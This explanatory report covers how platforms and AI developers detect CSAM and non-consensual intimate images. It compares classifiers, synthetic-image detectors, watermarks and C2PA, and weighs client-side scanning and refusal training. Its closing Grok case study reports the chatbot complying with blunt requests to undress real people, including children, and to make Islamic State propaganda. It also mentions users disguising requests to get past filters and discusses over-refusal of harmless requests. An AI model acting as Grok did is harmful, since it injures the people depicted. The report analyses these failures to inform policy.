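Three kinds of tool can help assess an image that isn't in any database. Classifiers identify what it appears to show, synthetic-image detectors estimate whether AI made it, and provenance marks record where it came from. Provenance marks can be signed metadata attached to the file or watermarks hidden in the image.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who has to cooperate | How it fails |
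|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | The picture | A score for a category such as CSAM | The platform, and an organisation that may lawfully train on abuse images | Misses unfamiliar material, flags innocent pictures |
| Synthetic-image detector | The picture | A score for how likely it is that AI made or altered it | The platform or police, and a developer who keeps up with new generators | New generators, compression, small edits |
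| Signed metadata | The file and its attached record | The tool and edits on record, or nothing | The tool's maker, every service that handles the file, and the user | A screenshot or an upload removes the record |
| Watermark | The picture | Whether one particular watermark is present | The tool's maker, and whoever runs the watermark's detector | The tool added none, or somebody damaged it |

Only the classifier addresses the question a moderator has to answer, which is whether the picture is harmful.

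### Classifiers

Developers train a classifier on pictures that people have labelled, for example as CSAM, adult pornography or neither. The classifier scores each new picture, and the platform flags those above a threshold it chooses. NCMEC describes classification as "uniquely capable" of finding CSAM that is new or hasn't circulated widely. NCMEC wants services that store, send or create images, including generative AI services, to use hashing, classifiers or both.

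A classifier would complement matching well, even if it missed many images. Suppose it recognises 70% of new abuse images the first time anyone posts them, and hash matching blocks the rest after five postings. For images posted six times, the two together would block about 75% of postings, compared with 16% for matching alone. For images posted once, they would block 70% instead of none. For images posted 100 times, the gain is only from 90% to 97%.

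The 70% is invented, because reliable figures for real classifiers are hard to find. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) says research in this area is sparse because countries define the material differently, the law restricts testing, and the work can harm researchers' welfare. *STRIKE* (2026), a taxonomy of cybercrime, cites 70% to 85% accuracy for machine-learning detection and says false positives remain a problem. That figure is second-hand, and it combines missed images with false flags. A tool that wrongly flagged 15% of harmless pictures would overwhelm any large platform's moderators, since almost all uploads are harmless. The tools platforms use must therefore either be much better than this or run at thresholds that miss a lot of abuse.

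Researchers can lawfully measure an easier task, telling whether a picture contains a child. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested automated ways of doing this on training data. On one set of captioned pictures, the best method that used both picture and caption found 93.9% of the pictures showing a child. It also flagged 35.0% of those without one, and only 35.2% of its flags were right, even though about one picture in six showed a child (calculated from the other three figures). That error rate is tolerable for cleaning training data but not for reporting a platform's users to the police. The test doesn't show that dedicated CSAM classifiers are equally poor, since their makers train them for the purpose and can choose a stricter threshold. But even a classifier that recognised children perfectly would have to distinguish abuse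 from a bath-time photograph or a picture taken for a doctor.

Companies' transparency reports don't show how well their classifiers detect new images. According to NCMEC, Meta says it found between 90% and 99% of the child nudity and exploitation content it acted on before any user reported it. This percentage doesn't measure recall, because the total excludes content that neither Meta nor its users noticed. NCMEC adds that platforms don't usually disclose how many images each type of tool detected. A platform could publish the same percentage whether its classifier worked well or found almost nothing.

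A classifier can recognise nudity in an intimate image of an adult, but the image doesn't show whether the person agreed to it. Knowing that AI made the image helps only a little, since people can generate nudes of themselves or of someone who doesn't exist. Platforms that ban all sexual content can remove such images without asking about consent, but pornography sites still depend on checks at upload and on complaints from the people shown.

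### Ofcom's rules on unseen material

The lawyer Graham Smith notes on his blog, Cyberleagle, that Ofcom's first code on illegal content, from December 2024, recommended automated detection only for known CSAM, by matching hashes and web addresses. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that some services also assess whether automated tools could find previously undetected CSAM, content promoting suicide and self-harm, and fraud. Smith objected that the proposal lacked concrete parameters and pointed out that the EU's Digital Services Act forbids general monitoring obligations of this kind.

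The final rules, published on 16 November 2026, are narrower. Large platforms will have to look for child sexual abuse images that nobody has seen or hashed before, but only in content that users share publicly (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Ofcom expressed "a high degree of confidence" in tools that find abuse images, but not in tools for other harms. It dropped the plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically. It will consult in spring 2027 on extending the technology to other harms, according to the online safety minister, Ian Murray (2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*).

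Parliament has 40 days to object. If neither House does, the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, which Martin expects to be in February 2027. The IWF welcomed the new responsibility for unknown material in *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from the UK culture department (DCMS).

Restricting the rules to abuse images makes sense, because the evidence a classifier needs is at least visible in the image, while a fraudulent advertisement may look exactly like an honest one. Ofcom's confidence is harder to assess from outside. Companies may have shown it good results in private, but the published figures are too limited to support "a high degree of confidence" in any particular tool.

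Ofcom has a separate power to order a company to use accredited detection software. The government's accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September 2026, and Ofcom hasn't announced any accredited tools, Martin reports. In its advice on those standards, Ofcom supported accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An audit presumably relies on evidence from the developer. If so, the public will still depend on vendors' own figures, even for accredited tools.

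The same package requires platforms to permanently ban adults who share CSAM, with exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report images they didn't want. An innocent user could therefore permanently lose their account over a classifier's false flag, as happened to the two fathers whom Google reported over medical photographs. Their pictures were in private storage, though, which the new duty doesn't cover. Limiting detection to public posts protects most families from that risk, but it also leaves out many of the places where offenders would choose to share.

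### Detecting whether an image is synthetic

A synthetic-image detector learns from two sets of pictures, one from cameras and one from generators. It looks for traces that generators leave, such as unnatural textures or statistical patterns that no viewer would notice. It then estimates the probability that AI made or altered a new picture.

These traces are fragile and vary from one generator to another. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites earlier research showing that detectors perform worse when generators change, and worse still when people compress, resize and re-share the images. Detectors may need the fine detail that compression alters, whereas a perceptual hash can ignore most of it.

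In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on pictures that had circulated as evidence for claims about public events. They searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media, and reviewers verified the evidence for each picture. The collection has 600 images that AI made or edited and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. All ten specialised visual detectors had lower balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on fakes and on genuine pictures) than they had averaged across eight other benchmarks. For 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the detectors returned "real". A majority vote among the detectors would therefore have missed more than a third of the fakes.

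Yu and colleagues also found that most detectors missed edits to one part of a photograph, even when they had correctly judged the original genuine. This is worrying for intimate images because a face swap or a "nudify" app may leave much of the original photograph in place. Cropping raised recall for most of the specialised detectors but lowered it for most general-purpose AI models that can read images. The benchmark contains no abuse images, so detectors might perform differently on them.

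A social media company's own results look more encouraging. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) reports that its detector reached 86.0% accuracy on Chameleon, a public set of highly realistic AI images, without training on that set. That was more than 20% better than ten earlier methods. The company then ran the detector on every post with more than 500 views, or millions of posts a day.

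The company used this system to show new and occasional users less from creators who posted AI content excessively, not to protect children. It added up the results for each creator and exempted those with high engagement. One wrong answer among dozens of posts hardly affects a creator's total, but a moderator or detective often has to decide about a single picture. An abuse image that 40 people see in a small group would also never reach the 500-view minimum. The company judged the system a success because viewing and session numbers rose by about 0.2%, but those numbers are weak evidence of how often the detector was right.

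Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images would be a poor filter for harmful content, because it would flag a generated picture of a cat and let through a photograph of real abuse. It is useful mainly when investigators already know that a picture is harmful and want to find out how somebody made it.

### Provenance marks

Signed metadata records a file's origin when a tool creates it, so checkers don't have to guess from the pixels. A coalition of technology and media companies maintains the main standard, C2PA. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its unit, the manifest, as a set of statements about where a file came from, how people have edited it and whether AI was involved. The tool's maker signs the manifest cryptographically and binds it to the file, so changing either one later breaks the signature. Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA in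 October 2023, Adobe has built the standard into its editing software, and several image generators attach manifests to their images.

A valid signature is stronger evidence than a detector's score, though it confirms only who made the manifest's statements and that nobody has altered them since. But screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove the manifest, and anyone can delete it before posting. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) concludes that the approach assumes that users aren't trying to defeat it and that hosts preserve and read the metadata. Neither assumption holds for people who make abuse images and the sites that welcome them.

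A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. Some are visible, like the small ghost icon that Snapchat puts on its AI images. Others, like Google's SynthID, are patterns that only software can find. The same company usually designs both the mark and its detector, so it can set the false-positive rate in advance. Nobody can do that for a detector that has to recognise every generator. But a watermark detector can't identify AI pictures from tools that don't add that watermark, and people can alter a picture to make the mark harder to detect. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes marking as limited but growing, and most common for images. Google and Meta have published watermarking methods and code, but it isn't clear how closely these match what the companies use.

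The larger commercial tools now mark much of their output. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of labelling under EU law, checked files made with a range of AI tools for marks before uploading them to four social media platforms. Files from CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway all carried C2PA metadata. A video from Gemini and images from OpenAI and Runway also had a SynthID watermark. Grok's image and video had neither SynthID nor a visible mark, so deleting the metadata would have removed every mark the audit checked for.

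Platforms don't reliably pass this information on. Nine of them, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, have policies that mention automatic labels based on embedded marks, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). But *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) concludes from Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube that a missing label is no reason to think a post is free of AI. Platforms can also wrongly label people's own work as AI-generated, and only Pinterest and Vimeo had policies that offered those people an appeal.

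Better labelling would help viewers judge a suspicious news picture, but it would do little for a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her. She wants the picture removed, which a label does not do. In such cases, provenance marks are more useful to investigators. If the manifest survives, it could show which company's tool made the picture, and the police could then ask that company for the account holder's details.

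### What "synthetic" leaves open

A detector or watermark can establish that AI made an image, but not whether the image is legal. That depends on what the image shows, how realistic it is and which country's law applies. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025) compares the laws of countries in INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting CSAM. Under the definitions it sets out, an image is realistic if it shows a real person or someone an observer couldn't tell from a real person, so a photograph and a convincing AI image fall into the same category. A cartoon may be just as synthetic as the AI image, but German law criminalizes only some acts involving cartoon-like depictions, as *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) notes.

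Correctly detecting AI involvement in an image does not establish whether a child is in danger. The image may show nobody who exists, put a real child's face on a generated body, or be a photograph of actual abuse altered with AI. The last case is an emergency, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that such alterations can hide the details investigators use to identify and locate the child.

Jon Rouse, an adviser on child-abuse investigations, says the first question in any case is whether a real child is at risk now. In *Detecting AI CSAM* (2025), an interview published by CameraForensics, which sells investigative software, he argues that detectors need to go beyond identifying a picture as synthetic and show exactly what somebody has done to it, such as whether the background is fake but the person is real. He also expects better results from combining detectors with provenance data, platform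 logs and links between cases than from any single classifier.

Investigators can't rely on a detector alone to find photographs of real children. Suppose police seize 1,000 abuse images, of which 100 are photographs of real children and 900 are fully generated, and a detector classifies 86% of each group correctly. It labels 212 images as real, of which 86 are photographs. This helps police decide what to review first, because photographs make up more than 40% of that pile, compared with 10% of the original collection. But the 788 images labeled as generated include 14 photographs of real children, so police still have to review every image to avoid missing them.

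Generated images also make older police tools less dependable. Rouse says they can "pollute" the databases that specialists use to identify victims, including Britain's CAID, and make it harder to follow established procedures. Analysts may spend days searching for a child who doesn't exist. But they can't safely drop a case just because a picture is synthetic, since a face swap made from a private family photograph may mean that whoever made the swap knows the child.

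## Encrypted services, unscanned sites and harms that need no audience

Hash matching and classifiers work only where a company can see the content and chooses to check it. Some services can't read what their users send, and others can but don't check it. Some material never passes through a service, and some harms are complete before anyone shares anything.

### Scanning before encryption

End-to-end encryption scrambles each message on the sender's device. The scrambled version that reaches the company's servers has no useful hash, because the same picture sent to two people produces two unrelated files. The company can still see whatever it doesn't encrypt, and recipients can report messages to it. Martin reports that Ofcom's revised guidance lets platforms judge an encrypted group by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms backed by a police report. Ofcom acknowledges that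 this may interfere significantly with users' privacy.

Software can check the pictures themselves only if it runs on the sender's device before encryption, as Robin Wilton of the Internet Society explains in TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026*. In this method, called client-side scanning, the app checks each picture against a hash list. If the picture matches, the app can refuse to send it, report the user, or both.

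Apple announced a system of this kind in August 2021 for photos being uploaded from a phone to iCloud. Privacy campaigners and security researchers objected, and within weeks outsiders had produced false matches for NeuralHash, the system's image-matching algorithm. Apple shelved the plan in 2022.

The security objection would hold even if the scanner never made a mistake. People use end-to-end encryption so that only the recipient can see what they send, and a scanner that reports matches defeats that purpose. Nothing technical restricts the scanner to images of child abuse, because the phone can't determine what picture a hash represents. A government that wanted to find everyone sharing a protest photograph would only need to get the photograph's hash added to the list. Once a company has a scanner, it can no longer truthfully say that it has no means of complying with such a demand, and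 refusing may be illegal.

Children also need encryption. The European Union's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) calls confidentiality a prerequisite for secure communication between abuse victims and their lawyers or a trusted adult. It also warns that malicious third parties could exploit any weakening of encryption.

Child-protection groups reply that checking images before encryption leaves the encryption intact. IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* recommends "upload prevention", which blocks known abuse images on the device, and compares it to malware detection. The reply is strongest if the app blocks the image without reporting it to anyone. The company then learns nothing about anyone's messages, and users lose only the ability to send images that are illegal to share. Victims also have privacy rights, and offenders violate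 those rights each time they share the images.

Blocking without reporting addresses the objection about disclosure, but not the objection that a government could add other material to the list. A government that added a protest photograph could no longer find out who sent it, but could still stop people from sending it. The IWF says that detection tools "cannot be used to monitor individuals or political content", but the safeguards it cites are legal limits and independent oversight, which a government can change.

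Upload prevention would also do less for child protection than scanning on a server. It would give police no leads, and an offender could keep altering a picture until the app accepted it. Newly generated images would pass unless the app also ran a classifier, which would produce more false positives. Upload prevention would mainly stop people from casually forwarding known images. That matters to the victims in those images, but it is a modest benefit for a measure that puts a scanner on every phone.

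### The UK position

Martin reports that on 16 November 2026, Ofcom told campaigners who wanted client-side scanning that it had no legal power over people's devices. It left the question to be dealt with under its separate power to order companies to use accredited detection tools. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), these orders, called technology notices, can cover child abuse content "whether communicated publicly or privately". Ofcom can also order a company to use its best endeavours to develop or obtain suitable technology.

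Ofcom has yet to announce an accredited tool under the UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), which ministers published on 4 September, so orders to use one appear to be some way off. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

A notice could still lead to client-side scanning. If Ofcom ordered an encrypted messaging service to check private pictures, the company would have to scan them in its app, give up end-to-end encryption or leave the country. Ofcom has not ruled out client-side scanning in future. It says its rules won't apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, though high costs or the need for design changes won't exempt a service on their own. The two sides disagree about whether scanning on the device compromises security.

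### What happened when scanning was interrupted

On 21 December 2020, EU rules on confidential communications began to cover messaging apps and webmail. Companies were unsure whether they could still scan messages, and some stopped. Reports of suspected child abuse from the EU fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, and IWF says the fall took 18 weeks. In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that allowed voluntary scanning, and later extended it to 3 April 2026.

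That exemption expired because the European Parliament and the member states couldn't agree on another extension. Germany's federal police, the BKA, had warned that reports would fall drastically, but they didn't. According to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), the BKA still received more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC. Reports had fallen slightly, but the BKA said the numbers often fluctuated and that it could not establish a concrete link with the lapse.

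The evidence doesn't establish Meister's conclusion that the exemption is unnecessary, because the largest companies kept scanning. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue the day after the exemption expired. They relied on other legal grounds, such as their terms of service, which a court might reject. IWF says that the 2026 lapse "exposed the consequences of political delays", but the only fall in reports it cites is the one from 2020. The two episodes suggest that the number of reports depends mainly on whether a few large companies scan.

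The exemption returned on 31 July 2026 and lasts until 3 April 2028. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records that members had voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting it, but rejection at that stage required a majority of all members, including those absent. The new version excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Companies that use the exemption must have a person confirm any previously unidentified material before they report it. They must also publish the error rates of their tools, starting within six months.

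Meta caused a separate interruption when it began to encrypt Facebook Messenger by default in December 2023, a change it finished in the summer of 2024. According to NCMEC's account to Congress in *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (Souras, 2025), reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because Meta had started to bundle reports about the same viral picture. Once NCMEC counted the incidents inside each bundle, the 2024 total was 29.2 million, still 7 million lower than the year before. Facebook alone accounted for a fall of about 6.9 million.

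Souras called encryption the "most probable factor". The timing and size of Facebook's fall support this. Meta also stopped reporting some legal images that broke its own rules, but NCMEC estimates that this removed at most 200,000 reports. Google, X, Discord and Microsoft each reported at least 20% less in 2024, and NCMEC could not explain why. Something other than encryption can therefore cause a large fall, and may have contributed to Facebook's.

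### Why reports are a poor measure of abuse

The number of reports depends on several things besides the amount of abuse. Roughly,

reports = A × v × d

where A is the number of incidents, v is the share that happen where a company can see and check the content, and d is the share of those that the company detects and reports. If abuse rose by 10% while v fell from 80% to 56%, reports would fall by 23%. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) builds a more detailed model, which separates illegal, detected, reported and uniquely actionable incidents.

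Companies and lawmakers can change v and d suddenly. Five companies filed more than 75% of the reports that NCMEC received in 2025, so a decision at one of them can change the worldwide total. Reports of online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes, rose from 186,000 in 2023 to 1.4 million in 2025. During that period, a US law made reporting enticement compulsory. Enticement may also have become more common, but these figures can't show by how much.

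Many reports don't lead to a criminal case. The BKA's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025) says that German police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353, or 52%, were relevant under German criminal law. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament, calls the rest false reports. Some may be false, but others may concern content that is illegal in the United States and lawful in Germany.

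A fall of 6.9 million reports therefore doesn't mean that police lost 6.9 million cases. More useful estimates come from an internal Meta document, cited in a court filing that IBTimes UK's *Unsealed court documents* describes. According to the document, encryption would have prevented Meta from proactively giving police data in 600 child exploitation cases and 1,454 sextortion cases. That is far fewer than the number of lost reports, but police might have helped someone in each of those cases.

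### Services that will not scan

Other services could check their users' content but choose not to. US law doesn't require them to look for abuse images, and hash lists don't help on a site whose owner welcomes the material. Stricter scanning on mainstream platforms may push offenders towards such sites.

The IWF replies that every barrier still stops some images from circulating, and that the aim is to leave as few places to share them as possible. This argument is stronger in the case of a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate than in the case of a dark-web forum. The teenager needs an app that their classmates use, so blocking the picture there defeats much of the purpose, whereas the forum's members have already chosen a place where nobody scans.

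When a site won't cooperate, the authorities can go to the company that hosts it. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who opposes mass scanning, told AFP that police should investigate suspects undercover and systematically find and remove public abuse material at its source, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). European police can reach much of this material, since 63% of the web pages that IWF acted on in 2025 were hosted in EU countries. But removing public pages doesn't help with private messages, and undercover officers can join only a small share of closed groups.

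### Material that stays private

Platforms cannot check an abuse image that someone generates and keeps on their own computer. Before image generators, people with private collections usually had to get the pictures from somebody else, so there was at least one transfer that a service might have detected. A generator makes that transfer unnecessary. Its user may still have to download a model or an adapter, but only once, and can then make any number of pictures.

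People can also trade pictures directly, on a memory card or in a small encrypted group. Hash matching becomes possible again if a phone automatically copies the pictures to a cloud service that scans them, or if police seize a computer that holds them. Even then, it finds only pictures already on a list, and a picture that has never left its maker's computer is unlikely to be on one.

### Extortion with a fabricated image

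In financial sextortion, an offender threatens to publish sexual images of someone unless they pay. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of this a day in 2025, 37% more than in 2024. Those figures include threats with real images. Offenders often pose as a young woman to persuade a teenage boy to send a sexual picture of himself. With AI, they can instead fabricate one from a photo on his social media account.

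One child told NCMEC that an offender claimed to have used AI to make a sexual video of them and demanded $850 in Bitcoin, threatening to send the video to all their friends. Such a threat harms the child as soon as they believe it, even if the offender never sends the video or never made it. According to Souras, the crime is often quick, sometimes taking only hours. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who have killed themselves after financial sextortion.

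Distribution controls can weaken an offender's threat to share a fake picture of a child. The child can submit the picture's hash to NCMEC's Take It Down service, and participating platforms can then block the picture. A child who knows this may be less afraid and less likely to pay. But a frightened child has to know about the service, have the file and act quickly, and the offender can still send the picture through an encrypted app.

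### Harmful text

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon or malware can read the answer and never post it. The same is true of guides to grooming and abusing children, which Souras lists among the things offenders ask chatbots to write. Any harm comes later, when the person uses what they have learned. A targeted fraud involves sending a message, but perhaps only to one person, and the fraudster can have the model write a different one for the next victim.

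Even when harmful text passes through a platform, hash matching is of little use against it. A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone adds a comma. Software can find near-copies by comparing short runs of words. For example, the scam message "Your parcel is held at the depot until you pay the fee" contains ten runs of three consecutive words. If someone changes "depot" to "warehouse", seven of the ten remain, so the software could still recognise the message. If a model rewrites it as "Pay the charge and we will release your package", none remain, though the message is just as useful to the fraudster.

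Hash matching works better for pictures than for written instructions. People usually want to share a particular picture, and altering it enough to evade a hash may spoil it. Instructions can be completely reworded and still be useful, and a language model can reword them in seconds at almost no cost. Matching works better for text that people value in its original form, such as an attacker's manifesto, because supporters tend to pass on the same document.

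A platform could use a classifier that looks for meaning instead of wording, but it might confuse harmless text with harmful text. A bank's warning about the parcel scam has much the same meaning as the scam itself, and a chemistry textbook may overlap with instructions for a weapon. In private messages, the law may also limit what the classifier can do. Under the EU exemption, which covers only child sexual abuse, companies may not use text-scanning tools that can deduce the substance of a conversation, only tools that detect patterns pointing to possible abuse.

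The operator of a hosted chatbot is better placed than a platform to detect misuse, because it sees the request as well as the answer. A polite email about an unpaid invoice looks harmless on its own, but much less so if the user asked for a message to trick a particular company's accountant.

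## Refusals and filters in models run by their developer

The operator of a hosted model can train it to refuse harmful requests and add separate software filters that check inputs and outputs. Chatbots usually have both. Image generators rely more on filters, because most produce only images and can't refuse in words. When a chatbot can generate images, a language model typically reads the request first and either refuses it or passes it to the image model.

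### How a developer trains a refusal

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. At this stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. The developer then trains it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, so that the model becomes likely to refuse similar requests.

Preference training strengthens the habit. People, or another model applying written rules, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. If the request is harmful, they choose the refusal. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

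P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a lead of 2 points means that judges would choose A about 88% of the time.

The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training worked perfectly, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

where β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the model used to comply with a certain request 95% of the time and refuse 5% of the time. If the refusal scores 6 points more and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e⁶, or about 403. The model now refuses about 95.5% of the time. With a lead of 10 points, it would comply about once in 1,160 attempts. The probability of a harmful answer can become very small, but this kind of training doesn't reduce it to zero.

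Training also leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. The penalty exists partly to protect its other abilities, and harmful and harmless answers often draw on the same facts. Explaining how to recognise a fraudulent email, for example, requires most of the knowledge needed to write one. Whether the model refuses depends on how closely a request resembles those in its training, so it may answer a request in unfamiliar wording that it would refuse if asked bluntly. Someone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals with further training, but users of a hosted model cannot.

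### The checks around the model

A hosted service can add several layers, most of which have a counterpart on social media platforms.

| Layer | What it examines | Counterpart on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The request and earlier conversation | None |
| Prompt filter | The wording of the request | None, since platforms don't normally see prompts |
| Check on uploaded pictures | Any photograph the user supplies | Hash matching and classifiers |
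| Output filter | The finished text or picture | Classifier at first upload |
| Account ban | The user's record | Account ban |
| Report to the authorities | Suspected crimes | Report to NCMEC |

The last four are distribution controls applied when content is generated, and they have the same weaknesses. Hash matching, for example, can stop a user from uploading a known abuse image for editing, but it can't stop the model from generating a new one.

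Seeing what users ask for helps the operator judge image requests as well as text ones. If a user uploads a photograph of a woman in a coat and asks for her to be put in a bikini, the operator can tell that she didn't pose for the result, but not whether she agreed to the edit.

Combining safeguards can be much more effective than using one. If a model's refusals and an output filter each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if both rely on the same words in the request, one misleading phrase may defeat them. A filter that examines the generated image is useful partly because it doesn't depend on what the user typed.

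### Refusing harmless requests

Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate requests, such as a nurse asking which dose of a drug is fatal or a shopper asking to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it. This problem is known as over-refusal. Preference training can make this worse if judges reward refusals whenever a request contains an alarming word. Developers therefore include harmless requests that look dangerous in training and reward the model for answering them.

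Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Safeguards that stop 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly decline 1% of the others would stop 9,500 harmful requests a day and let 500 through. They would also decline 99,900 harmless requests, more than ten for each harmful one they stop.

That ratio would be intolerable if every flag led to a police report, but wrongly declining a request usually only annoys the user and wastes some of their time. An operator can therefore set a looser threshold for declining requests than for banning or reporting people. It could reasonably decline every request for an edit that undresses a real person, even though some come from the person in the photograph.

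### What Grok's image tool allowed

xAI took a more permissive approach with its chatbot, Grok. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the history. In March 2025 xAI let users of X generate images through Grok's public account there, and about a month later it let them edit images. In July it introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which preserved faces better. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's.

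Users could also reply to a stranger's photograph, tag the Grok account and describe a change. Grok then posted the result publicly in the same thread. But Grok's app and website kept results private unless the user shared a link.

xAI told the commissioner's office that it had filters on requests and outputs, and that it used NCMEC's hash list and others. It blamed the abuse on "adversarial users" who disguised their requests with innocent-looking words. Some did, but many asked openly. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that "bikini" and "clothing" were among the most prominent words in image requests. Grok had also complied with plainly worded requests for Islamic State propaganda. Better disguise-proofing would not have been enough, because the safeguards were letting through requests that any competent filter should have caught.

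### Estimating the volume

Grok's account on X posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, took these counts from a company that collects posts on X. They say interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

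The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate, took a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives its counts. Bouchaud had Google's Gemini describe a third set of images and confirmed the proportions by checking 100 by hand.

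| Estimate | Images examined | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 31 December to 8 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised images of anyone, or 3 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; no total |

Much of the gap between the first two totals arises because CCDH included men and children, covered two more days, and treated swimwear as sexual. None of the three could determine whether the people pictured had consented, so the totals include an unknown number of pictures of themselves that people requested.

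CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing among 20,000 images. Applied to CCDH's total, that rate would give about 7,000, but Bouchaud's sample wasn't random and mostly predates the peak.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes CCDH's figure as at least 23,000 CSAM images. This overstates the data, because CCDH's definition of "sexualised" is broader than most legal definitions of CSAM. The number of illegal images was probably lower, but even a small fraction of the total would be thousands of images in under two weeks.

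### What xAI changed

The companies began investigating on 28 December, and Grok's account posted an apology the same day for an image of two young girls. On 8 January, according to xAI, it blocked the account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and restricted the account's image tool to paying subscribers. All 4.4 million images therefore appeared after the companies knew about the problem. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called the response insufficient and untimely.

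On 14 January X announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The measures applied to all users, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. xAI told the Canadian office that on the same day it had extended its block to Grok's app and website. Conger and colleagues, writing a week later, found that the app and website still generated sexual content in private.

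Tests support the reporters' accounts. Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) describes an AI Forensics analysis that found the tool could still make sexualised images after the announcement. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports a more systematic test. Nine reporters gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and one another in clothes and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often saying that the person pictured had not consented.

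The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports Reuters tests in which Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The drop could easily be chance, since a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. In 17 of the 45 mid-January cases where Grok complied, the reporters had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Only seven of Grok's 24 failures to comply across both rounds came with a message calling the request inappropriate. The others included generic errors and pictures of different people, so the reporters couldn't always tell whether a safeguard had worked.

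ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or near-identical request. Even if Reuters tried all 98 requests on each, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The requests were also blunt, so the result doesn't show how well those systems resist someone who hides their purpose. Reuters didn't test harmless requests, so the result also doesn't show how many honest users the systems turn away. But the comparison shows that xAI's competitors could already prevent this straightforward kind of misuse.

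### Repairing a model for everyone at once

The main advantage of hosting is that the operator can repair a safeguard for every user at once. Users can't keep an old version whose filter they have learned to get around. According to the Canadian office, AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled in late December, but in about 10% of those from 13 and 14 January. Some of that drop may have come from the paywall, or from public attention moving elsewhere.

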